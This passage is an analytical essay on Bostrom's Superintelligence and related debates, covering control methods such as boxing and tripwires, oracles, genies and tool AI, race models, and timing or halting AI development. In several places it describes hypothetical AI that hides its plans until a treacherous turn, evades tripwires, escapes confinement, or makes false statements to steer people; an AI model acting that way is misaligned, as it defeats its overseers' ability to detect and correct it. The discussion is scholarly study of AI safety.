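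In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to sceptical theism. Sceptical theists argue that suffering that looks pointless may serve some purpose beyond human understanding, so it doesn't count as evidence against God. Bostrom argues that an AI that looks safe may have plans that people can't detect. Danaher points out that if this is always possible, it is unclear what test could ever show that an AI is safe. He thinks this either reduces Bostrom's position to absurdity or gives people a further reason to share Bostrom's alarm. Bostrom could reply that tests of behaviour are only one kind of evidence, and that designers may know something about an AI's goals from how they built it. But that reply works only if the designers have a reliable way of giving an AI its goals.

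The problem of a sponsor controlling its developers hardly arises in Yudkowsky's plan, because the people who want the Friendly AI are also building it. He worried a great deal about the builders' mistakes, and wanted the AI to reflect humanity's wishes and not only theirs. Bostrom starts with two agency problems, so his analysis also covers projects in which a state or company employs the builders and may not trust them.

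### Eight control methods

Bostrom divides control methods into capability control, which limits what an AI can do (pp. 129–138), and motivation selection, which shapes its goals (pp. 138–143).

| Family | Method | General idea | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Limit the AI's contact with the outside world | It has to communicate with someone to be useful |
| | Incentives | Make cooperation serve the AI's own goals | People may lose the power to reward or punish it |
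| | Stunting | Limit its abilities or information | A safe limit may leave it useless |
| | Tripwires | Watch for warning signs and shut it down | It may avoid detection, or its makers may just restart it |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | State its rules or goals explicitly | Human values are hard to put into exact words |
| | Domesticity | Give it modest goals with limited effects | "Limited effects" is hard to define |
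| | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for finding the right values | The procedure itself has to be right |
| | Augmentation | Start with a mind that has decent motives and make it more intelligent | Its motives may change along the way |

A project could combine several of these methods. For example, it might confine an AI while trying to give it modest goals, so that one method could compensate if the other failed.

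Some readers thought Bostrom made confinement look harder than it is. *Superintelligence 13*, another post for the reading group, reports that the reviewer Brian Clegg wondered why people couldn't switch off a dangerous AI, by shutting down its power station if necessary. That would work if the AI ran in only one place and people knew it was dangerous, but the treacherous turn is a reason to doubt that they would know in time.

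The post adds that even successful confinement would not stop a less careful group from releasing its own AI, so capability control may only buy time. It allows that this could be too pessimistic, since a confined AI might do enough useful work to help people reach a more stable situation. The post also notes that Hanson thought the focus on values was misplaced. He argued that people trust their neighbours because they all live under the same laws, not because they share values, and that AIs could keep the peace in the same way. His argument suits a world of many competing powers much better than one in which a single AI is stronger than everyone else combined.

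Few of the methods were new in 2014. In "Thinking Inside the Box" (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had examined physical confinement, limits on information and control of motives for an AI that only answers questions. In an exchange published in 2011 by the charity evaluator GiveWell, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn called for research on "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if its behaviour departed from expected norms. Tallinn also mentioned the Oxford conference of January 2011, where Bostrom's manuscript was circulating, so the exchange doesn't show who had the idea first. Bostrom's main addition was to put the Friendly AI approach and its rivals into one scheme.

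### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In chapter 10 Bostrom compares four kinds of system, three of which he treats as agents with goals (pp. 145–158).

An oracle answers questions. People could confine it, give it modest goals and check its answers against those of other oracles. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. It could give misleading answers, and even an oracle that worked perfectly could give enormous power to whoever controlled it (p. 148).

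A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. It should follow the intention behind the command, not just the words, and it could describe the likely results before acting (pp. 148–149). *Superintelligence 15* questions how much such a preview would help, since a genie that unknowingly misunderstood its owner's values wouldn't know which details to mention. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to obey. Confining a genie makes little sense, because an owner who didn't trust it to act could ask an oracle for a blueprint instead.

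A sovereign acts on its own to pursue broad and possibly long-term goals. Nobody could confine it without defeating its purpose, and its designers would have to get its goals right the first time. But it has two advantages over an oracle. No operator could misuse it once it was running, and its designers could make it serve everyone.

A tool is software that, like most present-day programs, is not designed to pursue goals. Bostrom thinks this becomes less reassuring as a program gets better at searching for solutions, because it might find one that meets the stated requirements in a way nobody intended (pp. 151–155). In an experiment he describes, an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a component that seemed essential. It produced a makeshift radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. A more sophisticated program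 might also plan its own search, which would make it start to behave like an agent. Bostrom suggests that building an agent deliberately could be safer than letting one emerge by accident, since its goals would be easier to inspect.

He therefore doesn't call any of the four clearly safest. Oracles look best if the main danger is an AI with bad goals, but a sovereign may be better if the main danger is the person in charge. The categories also overlap in what they can ultimately achieve, because people could use one kind of system to do the work of another or to build one (p. 150).

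Yudkowsky had described similar systems earlier. In *Creating Friendly AI* he imagined a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as an operating system for all matter in human space and prevent people from harming one another without consent. He placed it between a wish-granting genie and a law of physics, and in Bostrom's terms it is a sovereign. Three years later he advised anyone who found a genie to lock its bottle away unless it paid attention to what they would want if they understood the situation. He thought giving someone a genie that would warn them about a deadly wish but still grant it was morally close to murder. Bostrom compares the categories more evenly and counts an owner's ability to direct a genie as both an advantage and a danger.

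### The argument over tool AI

Bostrom's pages on tools follow a debate that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, started with a long critique of the Singularity Institute, published on 11 May 2012. In one part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

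Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver decides whether to follow it. He thought a far more intelligent program could likewise calculate which action was best for some purpose and explain the result, whereas an agent would carry out the action. He distinguished this from an oracle, which in the discussions he had seen was an agent that people either confined or designed to want to answer questions. A tool would want nothing, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone.

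In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, written with help from Muehlhauser and Shulman, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that the proposal sounded simple only because it was in English. No program can score every possible plan. Even with a Rubik's cube, where anyone can check a solution, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. A program that planned better than people in general would have to invent new methods, as those researchers did.

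Explaining the plan would be difficult too. If the program predicted that a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer, people might have no way to check. Its designers could reward it for accurate predictions that people understand, but then it might give a patient a hopeless prognosis that came true because the patient believed it. If they rewarded it for good results instead, it might make false statements that led people to act in ways it predicted would bring those results.

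Karnofsky responded with a more exact proposal based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. A practical approximation of AIXI could print its plan and answer questions about it, and people would carry out the plan only if it looked safe. Karnofsky thought experimenting in this way would be better than trying to develop a theory of Friendly AI in advance. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI is defined to maximise something about the signals it receives. Nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world, so its plans wouldn't be aimed at what people wanted.

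Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how likely Friendly AI was to work. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. Yudkowsky replied that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, and asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those people would miss something.

Bostrom mostly sides with Yudkowsky, and his argument about powerful searches resembles Yudkowsky's about planning. Bostrom's argument applies less strongly to a program that only predicts what would happen if people carried out their own plan. Such a program searches for accurate descriptions, not ways to change the world, so it has fewer opportunities to find a harmful shortcut.

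The history of language models partly supports each side. Early chatbots had broad knowledge and only produced text for people to use, so general ability did not require an obvious long-term goal. But by 2026 developers were running such models as agents that carried out long tasks with little supervision. Even if tools are safer, people may turn them into agents.

### Controlling a group of minds

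Chapter 12 deals with how to give an AI values. Two of its methods, which Bostrom calls emulation modulation and institution design, start from minds or groups that already have some values (pp. 201–206).

Emulation modulation would adjust a brain emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs or by other means. Researchers could test a change on copies before relying on it. Bostrom isn't sure they could adjust the motives precisely enough for the emulation to remain safe once it became superintelligent. The experiments might also wrong the copies, and researchers who took that seriously could fall behind those who didn't.

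Institution design relies on the fact that an organisation's behaviour depends on its rules as well as its members. Bostrom imagines an organisation of emulations that increases its own intelligence in small steps. A few members receive a slight enhancement, and unenhanced members examine the results before anyone else receives it. The overseers are slightly less intelligent than the minds they check, but could outnumber them. They could also watch emulations far more closely than an employer can watch its staff, and restore earlier versions if something went wrong. Bostrom thinks the idea deserves further study and might work with other kinds of AI, though emulations would be easier to control in some ways and harder in others.

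The institute's staff had explored similar ideas, notably in Shulman's work on superorganisms and untrustworthy emulations, so in these pages Bostrom departs more from Yudkowsky's early writings than from the institute's work as a whole. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which Shulman later co-wrote, explains that digital error correction could preserve an institution's stated values almost perfectly for millions of years, whether or not those values were good.

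### How far Bostrom moved from Friendly AI

In these chapters, Bostrom can be read as turning a design project into a comparison of options. Yudkowsky told programmers not to think in terms of control, while Bostrom called the whole problem "the control problem". He considers confinement and oracles fairly, does not choose among the four kinds of system, and considers that the AI's owner may be the main danger. He told Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that he had aimed partly to break a big problem into smaller ones so that people could see which research projects to pursue. Brundage thought the book did this well. He praised its categories and its demonstration that most intuitively appealing safety measures are surprisingly dangerous, but added that none of the better measures was detailed enough to use soon.

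Bostrom can also be read as reaching Yudkowsky's answer less directly. At the start of chapter 12, he calls capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure" and says that people will have to master motivation selection unless they plan to keep superintelligence confined forever (p. 185). He then spends 43 pages on which values to give an AI and how to do it, compared with about ten on capability control. Indirect normativity is one of eight methods in chapter 9, but it takes up nearly all of chapter 13, where coherent extrapolated volition is the leading example. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2001 that designers should build an AI that could learn what is right instead of listing every rule themselves.

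The contrast with the institute had narrowed by 2012. In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky said Friendly AI specialists should be experts on the whole problem, including whether a tool or an oracle would be safer. He called it a "straw view" that they worked only on an agent that would carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes. Bostrom's manuscript was circulating by then.

The second reading describes Bostrom's conclusions more accurately, since he expects lasting safety to depend on an AI's values and thinks people should probably specify those values indirectly. The first better describes how he reaches those conclusions and how much he leaves undecided. A project that followed *Creating Friendly AI* would have little to fall back on if it got the AI's motives wrong, while one that followed Bostrom would also have imperfect methods of confinement and monitoring that might reveal the mistake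 in time.

The case for danger in chapter 8 doesn't depend on any of these categories, but the later chapters on values do. If people could safely confine a superintelligence permanently, or build a tool that never behaved like an agent, they could leave the problem of values unsolved. In 2001, Yudkowsky dealt with confinement mainly by telling designers to assume it would fail. Bostrom examines the alternatives one at a time and gives reasons to doubt each, so a reader who disagrees with him about oracles or tools can see which step to dispute.

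## Steering the order in which technologies arrive

People have to work out how to control a superintelligence before one exists. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how they might get enough time to do so. He considers which technologies to speed up, which to slow down, and how to stop rival projects from rushing each other into a disaster (pp. 228–254).

### Differential technological development

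Bostrom's main principle in this chapter is differential technological development. He argues that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk from nature or other technologies (p. 230). For example, they would try to have vaccines and protective equipment ready before anyone could make new biological weapons.

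A common objection is that this is futile because somebody will develop any feasible technology, so a country that cuts its own research only lets others get there first. Bostrom points out that scientists almost never raise this objection when someone proposes to increase their funding (p. 229). They may just be biased, but he also offers a more charitable explanation. Suppose an invention gives the country that develops it a small benefit but does greater harm to the world as a whole. If the harm will happen anyway, even a fairly altruistic country has a reason to develop the invention and take the benefit.

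Bostrom is willing to grant the objectors' main premise, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops (p. 229). The objection still fails, for two reasons (p. 230). Effort might stop, for instance because of an existential catastrophe. Even if every technology eventually arrives, it matters when each one arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then.

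Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, uses alternative histories to illustrate why order matters. People could have invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which would have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements on other planets by the time nuclear war was possible. Some inventions also came long after people could have made them. People were flying paper lanterns on hot air before AD 200, but nobody went up in a balloon until 1783. The order of inventions therefore seems to depend partly on chance, though this doesn't show that anyone can control it.

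Bostrom (2002) recommended "what I want to call differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*, though Sandberg credits the principle to Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom argued in the 2002 paper that nobody could completely enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential, and that with self-replicating nanomachines a single breach could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over how fast technologies developed and in what order.

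The phrase seems to be his own, but parts of the idea are older. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler argued for building defences against dangerous nanomachines before anyone could use them as weapons. Sandberg finds a precedent in ancient China, where the followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught cities how to defend themselves in order to make wars of aggression impractical.

### State risks and step risks

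Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk to decide whether delay is good (pp. 233–234). A state risk lasts as long as humanity remains in a particular situation. For example, the longer people go without a defence against asteroids, the more likely one is to hit them. A step risk comes from a particular transition and ends with it. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and crossing it twice as fast doesn't make it half as dangerous. With a fast takeoff, creating superintelligence might also be a step risk, since the danger would depend on how well people had prepared and perhaps hardly at all on whether the takeoff lasted milliseconds or hours.

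According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction between state risks and step risks, although Nick Beckstead mentioned it in July 2013, when Bostrom's manuscript was already circulating.

Suppose state risks add up to 0.1 per cent a year, and creating superintelligence today would carry a step risk of 20 per cent. Waiting ten years would add about 1 per cent of state risk. If safety research reduced the step risk to 15 per cent in that time, the total risk would fall from 20 to about 16 per cent. If state risks were 1 per cent a year instead, the same wait would raise the total to about 23 per cent, so it would be better not to wait. These figures are invented, but Bostrom thinks the world is more like the first case. He considers an existential catastrophe very unlikely within a decade if technology stayed as it is (p. 234).

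The same kind of arithmetic applies to whether superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, which could build things atom by atom. Bostrom argues that superintelligence would reduce the risks from nanotechnology, but not the other way round (p. 231). Suppose superintelligence carries a 30 per cent risk and nanotechnology a 10 per cent risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 30 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is 37 per cent. So it can be better to face the more dangerous technology first.

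That holds only if superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If developing nanotechnology first gave researchers time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 20 per cent, the total risk would be 28 per cent, making that order slightly better. Bostrom gave this possibility much more weight in 2014 than in 2002. In *Existential Risks*, he wanted superintelligence early because it would reduce other risks and people would have to face its dangers eventually. In *Superintelligence*, he says there are "quite strong reasons" to think that the danger will decline over several decades, mainly because researchers had only recently recognised the control problem and could still make a lot of progress on it (p. 231).

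### Faster computers and cleverer people

Faster hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. It would also let developers rely more on brute force and less on understanding, which might produce systems that are harder to control. If chips improve quickly, the first successful AI is more likely to have spare computing power, which would make the takeoff faster. Confinement would be harder too, because an escaped AI would need fewer processors. Faster hardware would also help small projects compete with large ones, which Bostrom considers a drawback if the large ones are more careful.

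One possible benefit of a faster takeoff is that it makes a singleton more likely, and a singleton could prevent later conflicts. Bostrom tentatively concludes that faster hardware progress is undesirable, but doubts that anyone could do much about its speed (pp. 240–242).

Bostrom is more positive about cognitive enhancement, such as selecting embryos for intelligence (pp. 232–236). Cleverer people would probably build AI sooner, but they would also make faster progress on the control problem. If enhancement sped up everything equally, people would have done as much thinking about control by the time AI arrived as they would have without it. Bostrom gives two reasons to expect enhancement to help more with control than with building AI. Developers can build AI partly by trial and error, whereas solving the control problem depends more on foresight and theory. Cleverer people would also be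 more likely to see that the problem matters.

He reaches the opposite conclusion for problems that people solve mainly through experience. If humanity has to learn to live without wars before a terrible new weapon arrives, and intelligence doesn't speed up that learning, enhancement would just bring the weapon sooner.

Here Bostrom disagreed with some of the institute's staff. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that faster economic growth makes a bad outcome from AI more likely. In his view, a project can build an unsafe AI by adding people and computers, but work on Friendly AI needs a few people to think for a long time, so growth helps the unsafe projects more. Largely because of this argument, Muehlhauser expected cognitive enhancement to do harm, and pointed out that smarter people are not necessarily more rational. Katja Grace disagreed with Yudkowsky and thought growth reduces the risk.

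Bostrom also discusses an argument for hurrying that Drexler had made about nanotechnology (pp. 238–240). Drexler argued that society will prepare seriously for a dangerous technology only once a large project to build it is under way. An early project would take longer, because the supporting technologies would be less advanced, so starting now would give society the most time to prepare. Bostrom calls this a "second-guessing argument" because the person making it treats other people as irrational and tries to exploit their mistakes. He doesn't endorse it, and he warns that if everyone argued like this, it would be harder to find out what anyone really thinks.

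### A race between two teams

Even if people agreed on the best order, competing projects might not keep to it. Box 13 in chapter 14 describes a race in which each team can get ahead by neglecting safety. The mathematics comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, who make these assumptions:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. A large *µ* means that skill matters more than taking risks.
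- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Each team makes the choice that is best for itself, given what the others choose. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

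Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable either of them is. They are in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to that team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning gains it *se*, and the benefit of cutting safety is *ε* × *se*/*µ*. The cost is an additional *ε* of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, or *ε*/2. At the equilibrium, the benefit equals the cost:

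***se*/*µ* = 1/2, so *s* = *µ*/(2*e*)**

If *µ* and *e* are both 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With *n* teams, each wins only 1/*n* of the time and has less to lose by cutting safety, so *s* falls to *µ*/(*en*). The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
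|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In all these cases, more teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities does too. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it, and two teams that know they are evenly matched will push each other into taking more. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, has neither of these reasons to take risks. If enmity is low, though, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

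Having more teams occasionally reduces the risk. If *µ* = 4, *e* = 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and favouring research in which recklessness brings little advantage. They are less sure about secrecy, because it can make trust harder to build.

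The model is very simple. It assumes teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, whereas a real team might race because it wrongly thinks its AI is safe. It also leaves out governments, which could intervene. In 2013, the authors thought real developers were close to the top row of the table, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 can test one another's released models, which puts them closer to the bottom row.

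### The case for collaboration

Bostrom thinks collaboration would slow down a race and have other advantages (pp. 249–253). Projects that worked together could spend more on safety and share their ideas about the control problem. A state that was falling behind would have less reason to attack the leader. The benefits of AI would probably also reach more people. He thinks the resources at stake would be so vast that a small share could satisfy most of what people want. Few people would therefore gain much by gambling on winning everything.

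Bostrom didn't think the world was ready for a formal agreement in 2014, so he proposed starting with a moral norm, the common good principle. Under this principle, people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and to serve widely shared ideals (p. 254). A company could accept this and still make a great deal of money, for instance by promising to share only its profits above a trillion dollars a year.

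Brundage agreed that collaboration was critically important, but complained that Bostrom didn't explain how to get competing companies to invest in each other. Bostrom's 2025 working paper "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI" partly answers this. It proposes that companies develop general AI under government rules, and that people around the world be able to buy shares in them. This should reduce enmity in the race model, because people who own shares in a rival lose less if it wins.

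### What the institute took and what it added

The institute's staff adapted Bostrom's principle ten years after he published it. In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. They regarded differential technological development as a special case, because their version also covers philosophy and basic science. For AI, it means that safety research should stay ahead of capabilities research. The Foundational Research Institute also used the phrase in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, which opens with Isaac Asimov's remark that science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom.

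Yudkowsky had a similar idea in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He called speeding up a good technology a "local" strategy, because one group can do it alone. Slowing down a bad technology requires most people to cooperate, and giving it up requires everyone to, which he thought was impossible. So he advised people to ask which technologies they would like to see first. He wanted Friendly AI to come before nanotechnology, because Friendly AI could help with nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not help with Friendly AI. Bostrom had made the same argument in *Existential Risks*, three years before Yudkowsky wrote his chapter. The institute may have influenced that paper too, since Bostrom thanks its co-founder Brian Atkins for comments, though he doesn't mention Yudkowsky there.

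Shulman wrote about races before Bostrom did. His institute paper "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" (2009) considered whether states close to an intelligence explosion could agree to limit their competition. It came out four years before the race model and before Bostrom's manuscript began to circulate. This part of chapter 14, like the rest of the chapter's strategy, is joint work.

Bostrom and the institute differ most clearly in how they hoped to change the order in which technologies arrive. Yudkowsky originally planned to build Friendly AI first, which meant entering the race and, in the model, adding a team. The institute had largely dropped this plan by 2013. Bostrom instead advises funders, governments and every project at once.

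The argument in chapter 8 that superintelligence is dangerous doesn't depend on any of this. Chapter 14 matters to readers who already accept that argument and want to know what to do about the danger. Brundage thought the chapter gave them little help, since Bostrom says hardly anything about which technologies to speed up or how.

### Future people and people alive now

For most of chapter 14, Bostrom assumes an impersonal moral perspective, as he states on its first page (p. 228). On this view, everyone counts equally, whenever they live, and it is good to bring more happy people into existence. He later asks what changes under a person-affecting perspective, on which a policy is good if it benefits those who are alive now or who will exist whatever people decide (pp. 245–246).

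Speed is much more attractive from the perspective of people alive today. Without a drastic improvement in medicine, nearly all of them will be dead within a century. Superintelligence might save them if it arrives in time. From the impersonal perspective, a delay that makes the transition safer is almost always worth it, because so many people could live in the future. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

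Twelve years after the book, Bostrom developed the person-affecting argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. Doing nothing isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

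People can also wait for AI to become safer. Bostrom derives the best waiting time from the initial risk *p*, the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (*m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400) and the rate *r* at which the risk declines:

***t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]**

If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch immediately. Some results:

| Risk of launching now | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
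|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. If it falls very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it hardly falls at all, most of them would die before waiting did much good.

How long to wait depends heavily on the moral perspective. In the case with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives a best waiting time of 9.4 years, when the risk is still 19 per cent. If the only aim is for humanity to survive, and other existential risks amount to 0.1 per cent a year (an invented figure), the best waiting time is about 38 years, by which point the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent.

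Bostrom then adds several complications. People should usually wait longer if they care less about the distant future or value each additional year of life less than the one before, but they should wait less if superintelligence would also make life much better. Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable people do.

Bostrom also argues that a pause would help most after developers can build general AI but before they fully deploy it. Researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. He therefore expects safety research to advance very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and much more slowly after that. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach general AI quickly and then perhaps pause for a few months or years.

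In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, the mathematician who had written about the book in 2014, treats this as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom is more cautious than that suggests. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told readers not to fixate on the numbers and explained that he had planned to analyse the impersonal perspective too, but left it out to keep the paper short. Someone who appears to be Bostrom also replied in the comments on the paper that the person-affecting stance is not the one he would endorse all things considered.

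### The call for a halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. According to Bostrom, they want the ban to cover the necessary computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, and they propose a treaty with no end date. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest that genetically enhanced geniuses could help humanity prepare for it. This brings them close to Bostrom's 2014 view of cognitive enhancement and far from Muehlhauser's.

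They disagree with Bostrom partly about the level of risk. MIRI's *The Problem* states that "human extinction is the default outcome" unless governments intervene to halt development. If the risk of launching now is 99 per cent, people in Bostrom's own model live an average of 14 more years with superintelligence and 40 without it, so his model also supports not launching. But if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch in the model is after about 16 years, which is very different from an open-ended ban.

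They also disagree about what a ban would do. Bostrom lists many ways a ban could backfire. Development might move to secret programmes, the military or less cooperative states. Computers might keep improving during the ban, making progress explosive when it ended. Enforcement might require a dangerously powerful authority, and a temporary pause might become permanent. He prefers a leading developer to use up its lead on additional precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leaders are now only a few months apart, so they have little lead to use. He also sees some promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

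Sandberg's survey of past bans gives some support to each side. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, but bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail under the opposite conditions. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres, which makes a ban easier to enforce, but many companies and states want it badly.

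### How much of this was there in 2014

The recent disagreement is poor evidence that Bostrom and the institute disagreed about bans when the book came out. In 2002 Bostrom thought a valuable technology was probably impossible to ban, and in 2008 Yudkowsky dismissed giving one up completely because it needed impossible unanimity. Bostrom is still sceptical, but Yudkowsky now calls for the kind of agreement he used to rule out. In 2014 MIRI was still trying to solve the technical problem, and it made campaigning for a halt its priority only about ten years later.

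In his earlier paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wrote that a coalition might have to attack a state preemptively if that state refused to regulate nanotechnology that could destroy the world. He now worries more about what such enforcement could lead to.

Two differences go back to the book. Bostrom called existential catastrophe a "plausible default outcome" (p. 115), which implies a much better chance of success than the near-certain doom that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. He also explained in 2014 why people who care mainly about those now alive should want superintelligence sooner, and the 2026 paper develops those few pages. But his emphasis has changed. In the last paragraph of *Superintelligence*, he named reducing existential risk as humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular perspective (p. 260).

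On speed, the two men have almost changed places since their exchange of 1998, when Yudkowsky was the one in a hurry.
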